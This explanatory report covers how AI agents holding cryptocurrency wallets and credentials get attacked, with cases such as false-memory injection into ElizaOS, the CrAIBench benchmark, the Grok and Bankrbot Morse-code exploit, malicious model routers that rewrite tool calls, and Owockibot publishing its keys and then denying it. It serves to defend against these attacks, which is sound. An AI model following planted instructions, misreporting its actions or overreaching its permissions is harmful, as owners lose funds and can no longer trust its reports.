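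A bank can reverse a transfer because it keeps the record. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that a blockchain has no central record-keeper. Once the nodes agree on a transaction, no single party can halt or reverse it. However, stablecoin issuers can freeze or confiscate tokens, and an exchange can hold stolen funds when a thief tries to convert them to ordinary money. Thieves can often avoid both controls by choosing lax issuers and exchanges, or by using services that hide where funds came from.

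### Three places to keep the key

The simplest arrangement puts the private key on the same machine as the agent. Google Cloud's guidance *Using MCP with Web3* (Delaroche, December 2025) reports that most MCP servers for cryptocurrency work only if the user supplies a private key. Delaroche recommends this arrangement only for tests. An intruder on the machine can steal the key, and the agent can make expensive mistakes with it. An agent asked to swap $500 for the token UNI might sell UNI instead, accept a bad price or buy the wrong token.

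Letting the agent create its own key in conversation is worse. Base, a blockchain that promotes wallets for agents, warns in its documentation that the key then appears in the agent's context. Logs may record it, and any service that relays messages to the model can copy it.

In the second arrangement, a separate service keeps the key and signs transactions when the agent sends a request. Delaroche describes a version in which the agent's host manages a wallet for the agent and the user loads it with a prepaid amount. This protects the user's main wallet, but the agent can waste the prepaid money or send it to a stranger, and anyone who hacks the host can steal it.

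The service also needs rules about what it will sign. Fireblocks, which sells a signing service, warns customers that its balance check is not a spending limit. A funded account will pay whatever price a merchant quotes unless the customer sets a rule against it.

Delaroche prefers the third arrangement for most users. The agent prepares an unsigned transaction, and the user's own wallet shows it in a pop-up and signs only if the user approves. He argues that developers can add this option easily, since a server that already prepares and signs transactions only has to skip the signing.

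| Arrangement | What a planted instruction can do | What someone who breaks into the agent's machine gets |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds the key | Spend everything in the wallet | The key itself, permanently |
| Service signs every request | Spend everything in the wallet | The ability to request payments until the owner cuts off access |
| Service signs within rules | Spend what the rules allow | The same ability, within the rules |
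| Person signs | Propose a payment | No power to sign, but a chance to alter what the person sees |

The last arrangement depends on the person checking each payment carefully. An Ethereum address has 40 characters after its prefix, and someone approving many payments a day may check the amount but not the address. The person also can't tell from the pop-up that an invoice is false. This arrangement doesn't suit agents that pay other agents unattended, and Delaroche expects those agents to need their own funds.

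### False memories in ElizaOS

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for building cryptocurrency agents, and by early 2025 its bots managed more than $25 million. It keeps private keys in plugins that the model can call but not read. In the Princeton-led study *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) still got an ElizaOS agent to pay them.

Researchers connected an ElizaOS agent to an account on the social network X and to an Ethereum wallet. Then they replied to one of the agent's posts, asking it to transfer 0.001 ETH to "my other account". The agent made the transfer, first on a test network and then with real money. They stopped this attack by putting tags around text from X and telling the model to treat tagged text as data.

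Their next attack targeted the agent's memory. ElizaOS saves conversations from all users and platforms in one database and adds past exchanges to later prompts. On the chat service Discord, the researchers posted a message formatted like this saved history, with false records directing transfers to the attacker's address. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent retrieved the false history and sent the money to the attacker.

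The prompt-based defences on X also all failed to block the malicious request when the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, apparently because the model took that transfer as a precedent.

An attacker who can write to the database can plant instructions without using Discord. In a separate test, the researchers added a line to the database telling the agent to redirect all future transfers, and the next transfer went to the attacker's address. Pellworth would face the same problem if its agent saved notes from support tickets. A false note that a supplier had changed its address could stay there for weeks until the next invoice.

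### What CrAIBench measured

Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark, CrAIBench, to measure these attacks. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks on them. The tasks cover basic blockchain operations, trading, and a third group that combines digital collectibles with votes in online organisations. A smaller part has 31 single-step tasks and 121 attacks.

The researchers delivered the same malicious instructions either in data that a tool returned or in a summary of the agent's supposed past actions. They tried three system prompts (the standing instructions to the model). The basic one had no explicit warning against manipulation, the second warned about risky instructions, and the third required the user's confirmation before any financial transaction. All three marked retrieved text as data.

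The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the multi-step tasks, combining all three groups.

| Model | Tool data, basic prompt | Tool data, warning | False memory, basic prompt | False memory, warning | False memory, confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59 | 58 | 93 | 92 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 29 | 95 | 77 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75 | 13 | 78 | 64 | 46 |
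| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2 | 1 | 75 | 51 | 40 |

Sonnet 3.7 followed almost none of the instructions in tool data but three-quarters of the false memories under the basic prompt. The test's design may explain part of the difference. In a sample transcript, the false memory appears as a message from the user, so the model had some reason to trust it despite the marking.

The confirmation prompt lowered the attack success rates, but the models also completed fewer tasks when there was no attack. GPT-4o completed 122 of the 135 tasks under the basic prompt and only 25 under the confirmation prompt, probably because it stopped to ask for confirmation and nobody answered. Sonnet 3.7 fell from 126 to 101.

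Further training of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model helped more. The researchers used 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary ones. Attacks on the single-step tasks then succeeded 1.7% of the time, down from 85.1%, and the model still completed 87.1% of tasks without an attack. But the training examples contained the same kind of attack as the test. The result also doesn't show how the model would handle longer tasks or an attacker who knew about the training.

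### Newer models and the fake bridge

These models are all old now. *Proof-Gated Signing* (October 2026), about a guard that checks a transaction's effects before it is signed, includes a small test of Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model. Each model operated a wallet in ten tasks, six of which contained planted instructions.

Opus and Haiku both ignored an invoice with a false address and a promotion for a fake trading pool. Opus also refused a malicious token giveaway and a request to transfer ownership of a contract. When a price-quoting tool returned a demand for an extra fee, Opus made the trade without paying it, and Haiku declined the whole task.

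A page of documentation named a fraudulent bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, and both agents proposed a deposit to it. The request matched the user's goal, so its wording did not reveal the fraud. The guard refused the deposit, as did a simple list of approved addresses. In a scripted version of the same attack, two setups that used a language model as the judge allowed the deposit.

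This is encouraging evidence about obvious attacks, but each model faced each attack only once, and the researchers had told the agents they were on a test network. None of the six attacks used a false memory, so the test doesn't show whether current models have overcome the weakness CrAIBench found.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) proposes that an agent should not operate alone unless it resists at least 99% of planted instructions. Even 99% is a low standard for an agent that controls a wallet and that strangers can message, since an attacker can post 100 replies on X for almost nothing.

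### How Grok's reply became a payment order

Bankr runs a bot, Bankrbot, that trades and transfers cryptocurrency on instructions people post on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. The X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, has one of these wallets.

Grok's wallet acquired funds by accident. Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, recounts that on 7 March 2025 a user asked Grok to suggest a name for a new token and then launched it through Bankr as DRB. Grok's wallet received a share of the trading fees. Later that day, another user talked Grok into giving away about 4 ETH of those fees. Bankr responded by making its bot ignore Grok, but the wallet kept receiving fees. ForkLog reported that Bankr's developer, who posts as 0xDeployer, explained that Grok "was not designed for responsibly managing its own wallet".

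Bankr later rewrote its agent, and the new version didn't include the block. An attacker exploited this in early May 2026 and has since deleted the post, but CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the sequence from other posts and the transaction record.

Grok's wallet first needed wider transfer rights, which came with a Bankr membership token. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker gave the wallet the token, while CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker had identified one in it. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code and got Grok to translate it. Grok's public reply was a plain English request, addressed to Bankrbot, to send 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and carried it out.

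Grok translated a puzzle, and Bankrbot followed a command from a recognised account. Both worked roughly as designed, and nobody stole a private key. The failure came from treating Grok's output as authorisation for Bankrbot to act. Bankr's team stated that it doesn't hold the wallet's keys and that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet. Grok's ability to post on X was therefore a payment credential, even though its replies were largely what strangers had asked it to write.

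Reports put the loss between $150,000 and $200,000. They all give the same number of tokens, but the dollar value depends on which DRB price the writer used, and that price changes quickly. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* gives about $174,000 at the time of the transfer. BeInCrypto gives both that figure and $150,000. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000.

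The final loss was smaller because, according to 0xDeployer, 80% of the funds were returned. A group representing DRB holders objected to his account. It called the transfer theft and said the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details. Companies can't count on recovering funds this way. Bankr has restored a stricter block on Grok and offers a setting that disables commands from X replies.

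### A mistaken gift and a leaked key

By most accounts, the agent Lobstar Wilde gave away even more, though nobody attacked it. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave the agent a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL, an X account and permission to trade. Strangers then created a token in its name, LOBSTAR, and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars of the token and sending it to people who begged for money.

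On 22 February 2026, a user asked the agent Lobstar Wilde for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens, all it had. Pash's retrospective, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, traces the error to a crash earlier that day. A tool name over the 200-character limit had made the agent's conversation impossible to reload, so Pash started a new one. The agent recovered its habits by reading its old transcripts, but it still didn't know that it already owned millions of tokens. It bought about $300 worth, then checked its balance and mistook the whole amount for what it had just bought.

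HodlFM, a cryptocurrency news site, reports an X user's rival theory that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misplaced the decimal point. Pash's explanation fits better because the transfer emptied the agent's holding of the token, which a thousandfold error would have done only by coincidence. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the transfer to a misread request, but according to Pash, the agent understood the request and misread its own balance.

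The loss is even harder to value than Grok's. HodlFM puts the market value at $441,788, and Finance Magnates puts it at about $250,000. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes but got only about $40,000, because few people were buying.

Owockibot lost much less in early February 2026, about $2,100, because its wallet held little. The agent, from the creators of the funding platform Gitcoin, used the wallet to pay for work on apps. It published the wallet's private keys in several places, including a public code repository. BitcoinEthereumNews' *Can AI agents protect private keys?* reports that the agent also denied doing so, and that some of the information it could reach was in plain text. According to OneKey, the project's founder halted the agent's cryptocurrency operations to redesign the system.

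A small wallet balance limits losses only if it stays small. Pash put $50,000 into his agent's wallet, and Bankr's users never deliberately funded Grok's, but both wallets received tokens or fees from strangers. *Agent Configuration*, a guide to one vendor's agent wallets, describes a feature that lets an owner automatically move any surplus into another wallet. It also describes automatic top-ups from the main account, up to a daily limit, which let an agent lose more than its balance.

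### Rules outside the model

A wallet's owner can have the signing service check each transaction against fixed rules and refuse to sign any transaction that breaks them, even if the model requests it.

Spending caps limit the amount of a single payment or the total over a period. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* now lists defaults of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. Under those caps, a thief would have needed 348 days to take $174,000, even if DRB's price had held steady. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, sets a default of 100 USDC a month for its agent wallets. Circle's caps count only USDC and the euro equivalent, EURC, so they wouldn't have limited a transfer of DRB or LOBSTAR.

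Circle requires a person to confirm cap changes with an emailed code, so that an agent can't raise its own cap. Stablecoin Insider points out that this fails if the agent can read the inbox, which is a danger at a company like Pellworth, where the agent handles customers' email. An attacker can also target the owner's controls. HodlFM reports that in March 2025 someone got into the dashboard of the trading agent aixbt and made it send away $106,200 in Ethereum. The attacker could easily have removed any caps set on that dashboard.

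A list of approved recipients blocks payments to any other address. Patlan and colleagues warn that such a list inconveniences users who often pay new people, and that attackers may manage to edit it. Bankr applies a cooldown period to its list, which makes a quick edit less useful to an attacker.

An agent can be given a temporary key, often called a session key, that is less powerful than the wallet's main key. Whoever holds the key to an ordinary Ethereum account controls it completely. A smart account is a program on the blockchain that holds the funds and can apply its own rules. The owner authorises a session key for certain operations, up to a set amount and until a set time, and the program rejects anything beyond those limits. The owner can also cancel the session key.

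The trading service CoinFello released a tool for AI-driven blockchain transactions in March 2026. *CoinFello Partners with MetaMask to Introduce OpenClaw Skill for AI-driven Blockchain Transactions* (Miller, 2026) describes how users keep their private keys and delegate limited permissions to the agent. Because the blockchain enforces these limits, they would still apply if a thief copied the agent's key and bypassed the signing service.

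Delaying a payment gives people time to cancel it, but only helps if they monitor pending payments. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, suggests delaying an agent's actions so that others can challenge them and penalise whoever approved a wrong one.

The table applies each rule to the cases above, assuming that a signing service enforces the cap, list and delay, and that the wallet can correctly value any token in dollars.

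| Case | $500 cap | Approved recipients | Session key | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElizaOS pays 0.001 ETH to a stranger | No, too small | Stops it | Stops it only if the key's limits name recipients | Stops it if someone notices |
| False memory redirects a transfer | Stops only large transfers | Stops it | Stops it only if the key's limits name recipients | Stops it if someone checks the address |
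| Fake bridge | Stops only large deposits | Stops it | Stops it only if the key's limits name contracts | Stops it if someone recognises the fake |
| Grok and Bankrbot | Stops it, but $500 a day could still leave | Stops it | Depends on the limits, since nobody stole a key | Stops it if someone notices |
| Lobstar Wilde | Stops it and allows the intended gift | Stops it, along with the intended gift | Stops it if the key has a similar cap | Stops it if Pash checks |
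| Owockibot | No, the thief has the key | No, the thief has the key | Limits the loss until the key expires | No, the thief has the key |

Owockibot is the exception because its agent could read the main key. If a signing service had held that key from the start, the agent could not have published it.

A list of approved recipients stops the most cases. It works for Pellworth's supplier payments, which go to the same few companies every month, but not for refunds in digital currency, because each customer has a different address. Pellworth could pay those refunds from a second wallet with a small balance and a low cap. Neither wallet's rules would catch a modest refund for a payment that a node had falsely reported, so Pellworth would still need to compare reports from different nodes.

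## How one compromised connection exposes the others

The engineer who connected Pellworth's agent saved all five credentials on the cloud server where it runs. Someone who steals the cloud token can open that server and copy the database password, the payment key, the node key and the wallet's private key, which is enough to empty the wallet. The potential damage from losing one credential therefore includes the damage from losing everything else it gives access to.

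### Adding up the reachable loss

These dependencies form a graph in which each credential is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that someone who holds A can use it to obtain B. Security researchers have long drawn similar diagrams, called attack graphs, to show how an intruder could move through a network. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) cites two examples from 2002.

Pellworth's cloud token exposes the other four credentials. The database password exposes only the payment key, because the shop's software stores that key in a settings table. The private table in the Supabase demonstration similarly held tokens. The payment, wallet and node keys don't expose any other credentials.

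Suppose that misuse of the database password alone would cost Pellworth $200,000. The corresponding figures are $50,000 for the cloud token, $30,000 for the payment key, $20,000 for the wallet key and $5,000 for the node key. These amounts are illustrative, not estimates from real companies. The reachable loss of a credential is its own loss plus the loss from every other credential a thief can get to by following the arrows, counting each one once:

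- Cloud token: $50,000 + $200,000 + $30,000 + $20,000 + $5,000 = $305,000
- Database password: $200,000 + $30,000 = $230,000

Pellworth might respond by moving the payment and wallet keys to a separate service that neither the cloud account nor the database can open. This would remove three arrows, two leading to the payment key and one to the wallet key. If the engineer takes the payment key off the server but leaves a copy in the settings table, the cloud token's reachable loss stays at $305,000 because a thief can still get the key through the database. With all three arrows gone, the reachable loss falls to $255,000 for the cloud token and $200,000 for the database password.

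That is a modest gain, because most of the loss comes from the database password. Separation limits where a thief can go next but doesn't change what the stolen credential can do. Pellworth also needs to narrow the password's scope. Suppose it gives the agent a database role that can only read two tables, and that misuse of this role would cost $20,000. The role can't read the settings table, so its arrow to the payment key disappears too.

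| Stolen credential | Original setup | Payment and wallet keys separated | Narrower database role | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud token | $305,000 | $255,000 | $125,000 | $75,000 |
| Database credential | $230,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

In this example, narrowing the database role helps more than separating the keys. If the wallet held $500,000, separating the keys would cut the cloud figure more, from $785,000 to $255,000, while narrowing the role would cut it only to $605,000.

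The $75,000 figure also depends on two other steps. Pellworth has to remove the old administrator password from the server, or the thief will use that instead. It must also remove the cloud token's permission to copy the database's storage and backups, which contain the same records. Someone who can attach a copy of the disk to a new server can read the records without a database password.

Reachable loss is better for ranking credentials than for predicting how much a company will lose. It leaves out the chance that someone will steal a given credential, and it adds up losses that can overlap. For example, a thief who deletes the database through the cloud account can't delete it again with the password. Reachable loss also covers only the arrows the company knows about. Crane had no reason to draw an arrow from an unrelated file to PocketOS's production database until the agent found the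 token in that file.

### Drift and the keys in support records

Access to one system can lead to access to another because somebody typed a credential in the wrong place. In August 2025, thieves used OAuth tokens stolen from Salesloft's chat product Drift to enter its customers' Salesforce accounts, which hold records of clients, sales and support cases. The tokens were valid because the companies had connected Drift to Salesforce themselves.

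*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) traces the campaign from 8 August to at least 18 August and attributes it to a group that Google calls UNC6395. The thieves counted each company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported large amounts of data. One query could return up to 10,000 support cases. They then searched the exported text for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Google's investigators judge that the thieves mainly wanted to collect credentials.

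People paste keys into support cases when they want help with a problem, and the keys stay there after the case closes. A list of a company's official connections would have shown that Drift was connected to Salesforce, but not that keys stored in Salesforce gave access to the company's cloud account.

Finding these hidden links takes little skill. The identifiers of long-term Amazon keys begin with AKIA, so the thieves and the owners could find them with the same text search. Larsen and colleagues recommend that affected companies search their records for AKIA, Snowflake's web address and words such as "password", then replace any secret they find. Pellworth could do this with its support tickets before anyone steals them.

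Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. That stopped the thieves from using the tokens to export more records, but it didn't cancel any Amazon keys they had already copied. Each of those keys belonged to a different company and had to be replaced separately. The thieves deleted their query jobs to hide their activity, but the logs remained, so companies could still check which records the thieves had exported.

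The theft also extended beyond Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

Larsen and colleagues confirm that the thieves exported data from Salesforce, accessed email and searched for keys. They do not report that the thieves used any of the keys to enter an Amazon or Snowflake account. The affected companies still had to replace the keys, because a copied key works until its owner cancels it.

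### From an AI tool to other companies' secrets

In April 2026, an attacker broke into Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for other companies. Vercel (2026) traced the break-in to Context.ai, a small AI tool that one of its employees used. The attacker compromised Context.ai and used that access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, then used the Google account to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables.

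Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include API keys and database passwords. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value later. The attacker decrypted variables that weren't marked this way. Vercel calls these "non-sensitive", but they could include a production database password that a customer hadn't marked. Vercel told customers to treat any keys, passwords or tokens among these variables as potentially exposed.

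If Pellworth had hosted its shop on Vercel and saved its five credentials as variables not marked sensitive, the attacker could have obtained all of them. The reachable loss would have been $305,000, from an attack that began with a tool Pellworth had never used, at a company it might never have heard of. Pellworth can't draw that part of the graph because it doesn't know which apps its suppliers' employees have connected to their work accounts, but it can reduce the loss by marking its variables as sensitive and limiting what each key can do.

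Vercel first identified a limited group of customers whose variables the attacker had compromised, then found a few more accounts. During the same review, it found other customer accounts with signs of compromise that appeared unrelated to this incident. It also worked with GitHub, Microsoft and others to check the software packages it publishes, and found no tampering. Altered packages could have given the attacker a way into the systems of anyone who installed them.

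The table separates what the investigators confirmed from what the stolen secrets might have allowed.

| Incident | Confirmed access | Possible further access |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | Records from numerous companies' Salesforce accounts; email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts | Amazon, Snowflake and other accounts whose keys were in the records; other services connected to Drift |
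| Vercel, April 2026 | One employee's Google and Vercel accounts; some internal systems; unmarked variables of a limited group of customers | Customers' databases and other services that the variables unlock; accounts of other Context.ai users |

In both incidents, attackers relied on stolen tokens rather than a misbehaving model. The evidence for this is direct for Drift and slightly less direct for Vercel. Vercel attributes its break-in to a wider compromise of Context.ai's Google OAuth app, which might have affected hundreds of users at many organisations, but it does not describe exactly how the attacker got from the app into the employee's account. Whatever that step was, better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have helped in either incident.

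Vercel closed the incident on 16 October. It warns customers that deleting a project or even an account isn't enough, because the secrets saved there may still give access to other systems. The customer has to revoke each secret at the service that issued it, and should do so before deleting the project, while they can still see which secrets it held.

### Routers between the agent and its model

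An agent's connection to its language model can also expose its other connections. Many developers reach models through a router, a service that takes requests in one format and forwards them to various model providers. Routers let developers switch models easily with a single account, and some resell access cheaply. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 1.25 million downloads of a single template for building a router.

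The agent encrypts its messages, but the router decrypts them and sends them to the provider over a second encrypted connection. The router therefore has the whole conversation in readable form, including the agent's instructions, tool results and the model's tool calls. A dishonest router operator can copy or change this text.

A router that changes tool calls can do more harm than one that only reads them. Suppose Pellworth's model issues a call to look up order 4471, and the router replaces it with a call for a $900 refund. The runtime attaches the payment key as usual and sends the refund to the processor. The router never has the payment key, and the model never receives a malicious instruction that it could refuse. Unless something checks the calls, whoever runs the router can use every tool the agent has.

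In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers for both kinds of abuse. They bought access to 28 through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They planted canary credentials, working keys with no real use, so any attempt to use one shows that somebody has taken it.

Nine routers, one paid and eight free, injected malicious code into responses. Two of them used triggers to avoid detection, so a short test could have missed them. Seventeen routers accessed the researchers' Amazon keys, and one drained ether from a wallet whose private key the researchers had sent through it.

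About 2% of the routers injected code and about 4% used the Amazon keys, but these percentages describe cheap resellers and free services, not the large commercial routers. The 4% is also a minimum for theft, because a router that copied a key and saved it for later would have passed the test.

Honest operators can expose their customers too. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and other people used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. The researchers also set up weakly protected decoys, which processed 2 billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In 401 sessions, the agent was already running in "YOLO mode", which would have let it run a command altered by an attacker without waiting for a person's approval.

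Running a router on one's own server removes the outside operator, but the software can still have flaws. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* covers eleven security advisories for LiteLLM, a widely used self-hosted router. One flaw let any logged-in user make the router send out its keys for the model providers.

Companies can check responses before acting on them. In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues evaluated a policy gate that blocks any tool call it can't approve, a screen for unusual responses, and a log that nobody can edit. The screen flagged 89% of plain injections but only about half of those designed to evade it. The log helps a company find out what happened but doesn't stop the first bad refund.

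A more complete solution would be for the model provider to sign each response. Pellworth's runtime could then verify that a refund request came from the model and reject anything a router had changed. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that offered this in April. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes an alternative called AEGIS, in which a router handles readable text only inside an enclave. An enclave is an isolated area of a processor, and the customer can check that it is running the expected software. AEGIS blocked all four types of router attack in its designers' tests.

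Signed responses would stop a router from changing a tool call, but not from copying a password in the conversation. An enclave at the router could stop both, but it wouldn't protect a conversation after it reached the provider.

### What happened to the keys Dragos planted

Between July and November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos tested whether the companies that run AI models kept prompts private. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that Dragos researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and canary credentials, including Amazon keys to empty accounts, so if someone opened a link or used a key, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from.

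The study found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the providers knew it had been breached until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred planted Amazon keys. Within hours, the attackers tried some of the keys, looked for more credentials and tried to create their own users in the accounts. In total, the planted keys appeared in tens of thousands of requests to Amazon.

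The attackers used one credential to look for others, as the reachable-loss calculation assumes a thief will. New user accounts would have let them return after the owner cancelled the first key. They found nothing of value because the accounts they reached were empty. Dragos concluded that they had almost certainly copied real customers' requests as well as the test prompts, since the providers handled both together, but its keys could show only what happened to its own prompts.

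In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Dragos's own account, Moore (2026) also reports that providers ignored customers' privacy settings. Under one common setting, zero data retention, a provider agrees not to routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. Attackers inside two of the breached providers took requests with this setting. Constantin quotes Moore as saying that a privacy setting doesn't help once an attacker is inside.

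Some prompts leaked without a break-in. One marketplace, which Dragos did not name, sends each request to the cheapest reseller, who can turn on logging and keep the customer's prompts. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the sellers the researchers traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. These sellers were trying the planted logins on Dragos's test servers one at a time.

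Dragos also found that the systems of a Chinese AI lab had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. Opening a link can be harmful if the link works as a credential, as password-reset and private file-sharing links often do. The Chinese company MiniMax later disclosed that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of those links. MiniMax disabled the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the links from its logs. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or responses had otherwise gone to third parties.

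OpenRouter, a large routing service, forwards requests to many of these hosting providers. On 22 November, it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. The findings did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself. By 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the providers it removed and Dragos had not named the three that were breached, so the two groups may not be the same.

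Pellworth's exposure depends on whether its credentials enter the conversation. The runtime normally keeps the payment key out. But if the agent reads the server's settings while investigating a fault, all five credentials enter the conversation, and the runtime resends them to the provider at every later step. A thief at the provider who copied one of those requests could cause the full $305,000 of reachable loss.

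Keeping secrets out of tool results removes those arrows, although stolen prompts would still reveal customers' messages. Pellworth could also use fewer intermediaries. Dragos advises sending sensitive material directly to the service provider, which leaves fewer places where someone can read it, though the provider could still be breached. Running a model on one's own hardware avoids outside providers. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos considers running one worthwhile for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

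Dragos also recommends that companies plant canary keys in their own prompts. Pellworth could put one beside the real credentials in its server settings and replace them all if anyone uses it. The canary can't stop a thief, and the alarm will come late or not at all if the thief tries the real keys first or recognises the canary.

### Permissions that combine across agents

Pellworth could try to separate its credentials by splitting the agent in two. A support agent would get the narrow database role and the payment key, and an operations agent would get the cloud token, wallet key and node key. Neither could read the other's credentials. But when a customer reported a technical fault, the support agent would add a task to a queue, and the operations agent would carry it out. A customer could plant an instruction that passes through the queue and makes the operations agent delete a server.

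The credential graph has no arrow for this, because the customer never obtains the cloud token. Parisel's July 2026 paper proposes a second kind of graph, in which the points are agents and an arrow means one agent might influence another. An arrow can run from the support agent to the operations agent because the support agent writes to a queue that the operations agent reads. If two agents can message each other directly, Parisel treats influence as possible in both directions, because a reply can carry a planted instruction as easily as a request can.

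An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes every action available to it or to the agents it can influence, directly or through others. For the support agent, that would include deleting servers and paying suppliers, although it has no credential for either. A review that checked each agent's permissions separately would miss this.

Large companies have many shared files and queues, so Parisel keeps only arrows that join sufficiently distant parts of the organisation. The method arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top and smaller divisions below. The distance between two resources is

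distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the number of levels from the top down to the smallest division that contains both, and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the data. Each extra level that two resources share divides the distance by four, before the multiplier. For agents that share a file or queue, the influence score is the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. The company chooses a threshold and ignores lower scores.

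Parisel's example is an invented company in which Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is one level below the top. One agent writes a market-risk report in Finance and submits evidence to a review queue. A second agent reads the queue, can also read a deployment policy in Engineering, and decides whether to release a file to the first agent. For the report and the policy, D is 1 and F is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75 × 2^−3, or 0.21875. This exactly meets the example's threshold, so the arrow stays.

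Each agent is also within a separate limit of 0.5 on the spread of its own and reachable permissions. The pair still fails the review because the agent requesting the file can influence the agent that decides whether to release it. Parisel calls this "decision manipulation". A similar problem arises at Pellworth if one agent writes up refund requests and another approves them from that write-up. A false claim in a customer's ticket could pass through the first agent and lead the second to approve the refund, so the approval wouldn't be an independent check.

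The method flags two other combinations. An agent that can approve access may influence the agent that will use it, or a chain of influence may connect areas that the company wants to keep apart, such as production and financial control. Parisel calls all three "collusion", but one compromised agent or a badly designed workflow is enough to cause them, even if no agent intends it.

The threshold can hide serious problems. In the example, two resources within Finance can be at most 0.0625 (2 × 2^−5) apart, below the threshold of 0.21875. Two finance agents that touched nothing outside their division would therefore never have an arrow between them, even if one approved the other's payments. Lowering the threshold would reveal the connection, but it would also add arrows elsewhere to review.

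Parisel acknowledges other limits. The distance is the same whether an agent can read a resource or delete it, and the model leaves out timing and financial loss. An arrow means that influence is possible, not that a planted instruction would arrive intact. The paper includes no test of the method on a real company, so it provides no evidence of how many dangerous combinations the method would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

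Pellworth has only two agents, so it doesn't need the formula. The engineer can list what each agent writes and what the other reads, and the task queue will be on both lists. If the queue accepts only a server's name and the word "restart" instead of free text, a customer who takes over the support agent can still make the operations agent restart a server needlessly, but can't use the queue to make it delete one.

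## Setting the scope of each credential

Pellworth's engineer gave the agent an administrator's password because it was sure to work. Scoping a credential takes longer, because somebody has to write down each operation the agent performs and then find the narrowest credential that allows it. The work is worthwhile when the service enforces the limits, because the service then rejects any operation outside them, whatever text the agent has read.

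### Listing the operations

"Handle refunds" is too vague to turn into permissions. At Pellworth it means looking up an order, finding the payment for it and asking the processor to return some or all of the money. Each of those operations needs up to six limits. For the last one, they might be:

- Operation: create a refund, with no right to create charges or payouts
- Resource: payments for Pellworth's own orders
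- Environment: the live account for the working agent, the test account for anyone developing it
- Amount: $2,000 per refund, enough for the most expensive camera, and $5,000 a day
- Recipient: the card that made the payment
- Lifetime: one hour, after which the agent's software must get a new credential

Yang and colleagues measured some of the behavior these limits address, testing tool choice in scenarios that cover five kinds of excess privilege. Qwen3.5-397B made an over-privileged choice in 42.4% of scenarios where the excess was extra authority and 45.7% where it was skipping a safety check, but in only 13.1% where the tool reached more users or systems than necessary. GPT-5.2 made such choices far less often, and its highest rate was 16.5%, for access that outlasted the task. A company that limits only which records its agent can reach would not address the kinds of excess these models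 chose most often.

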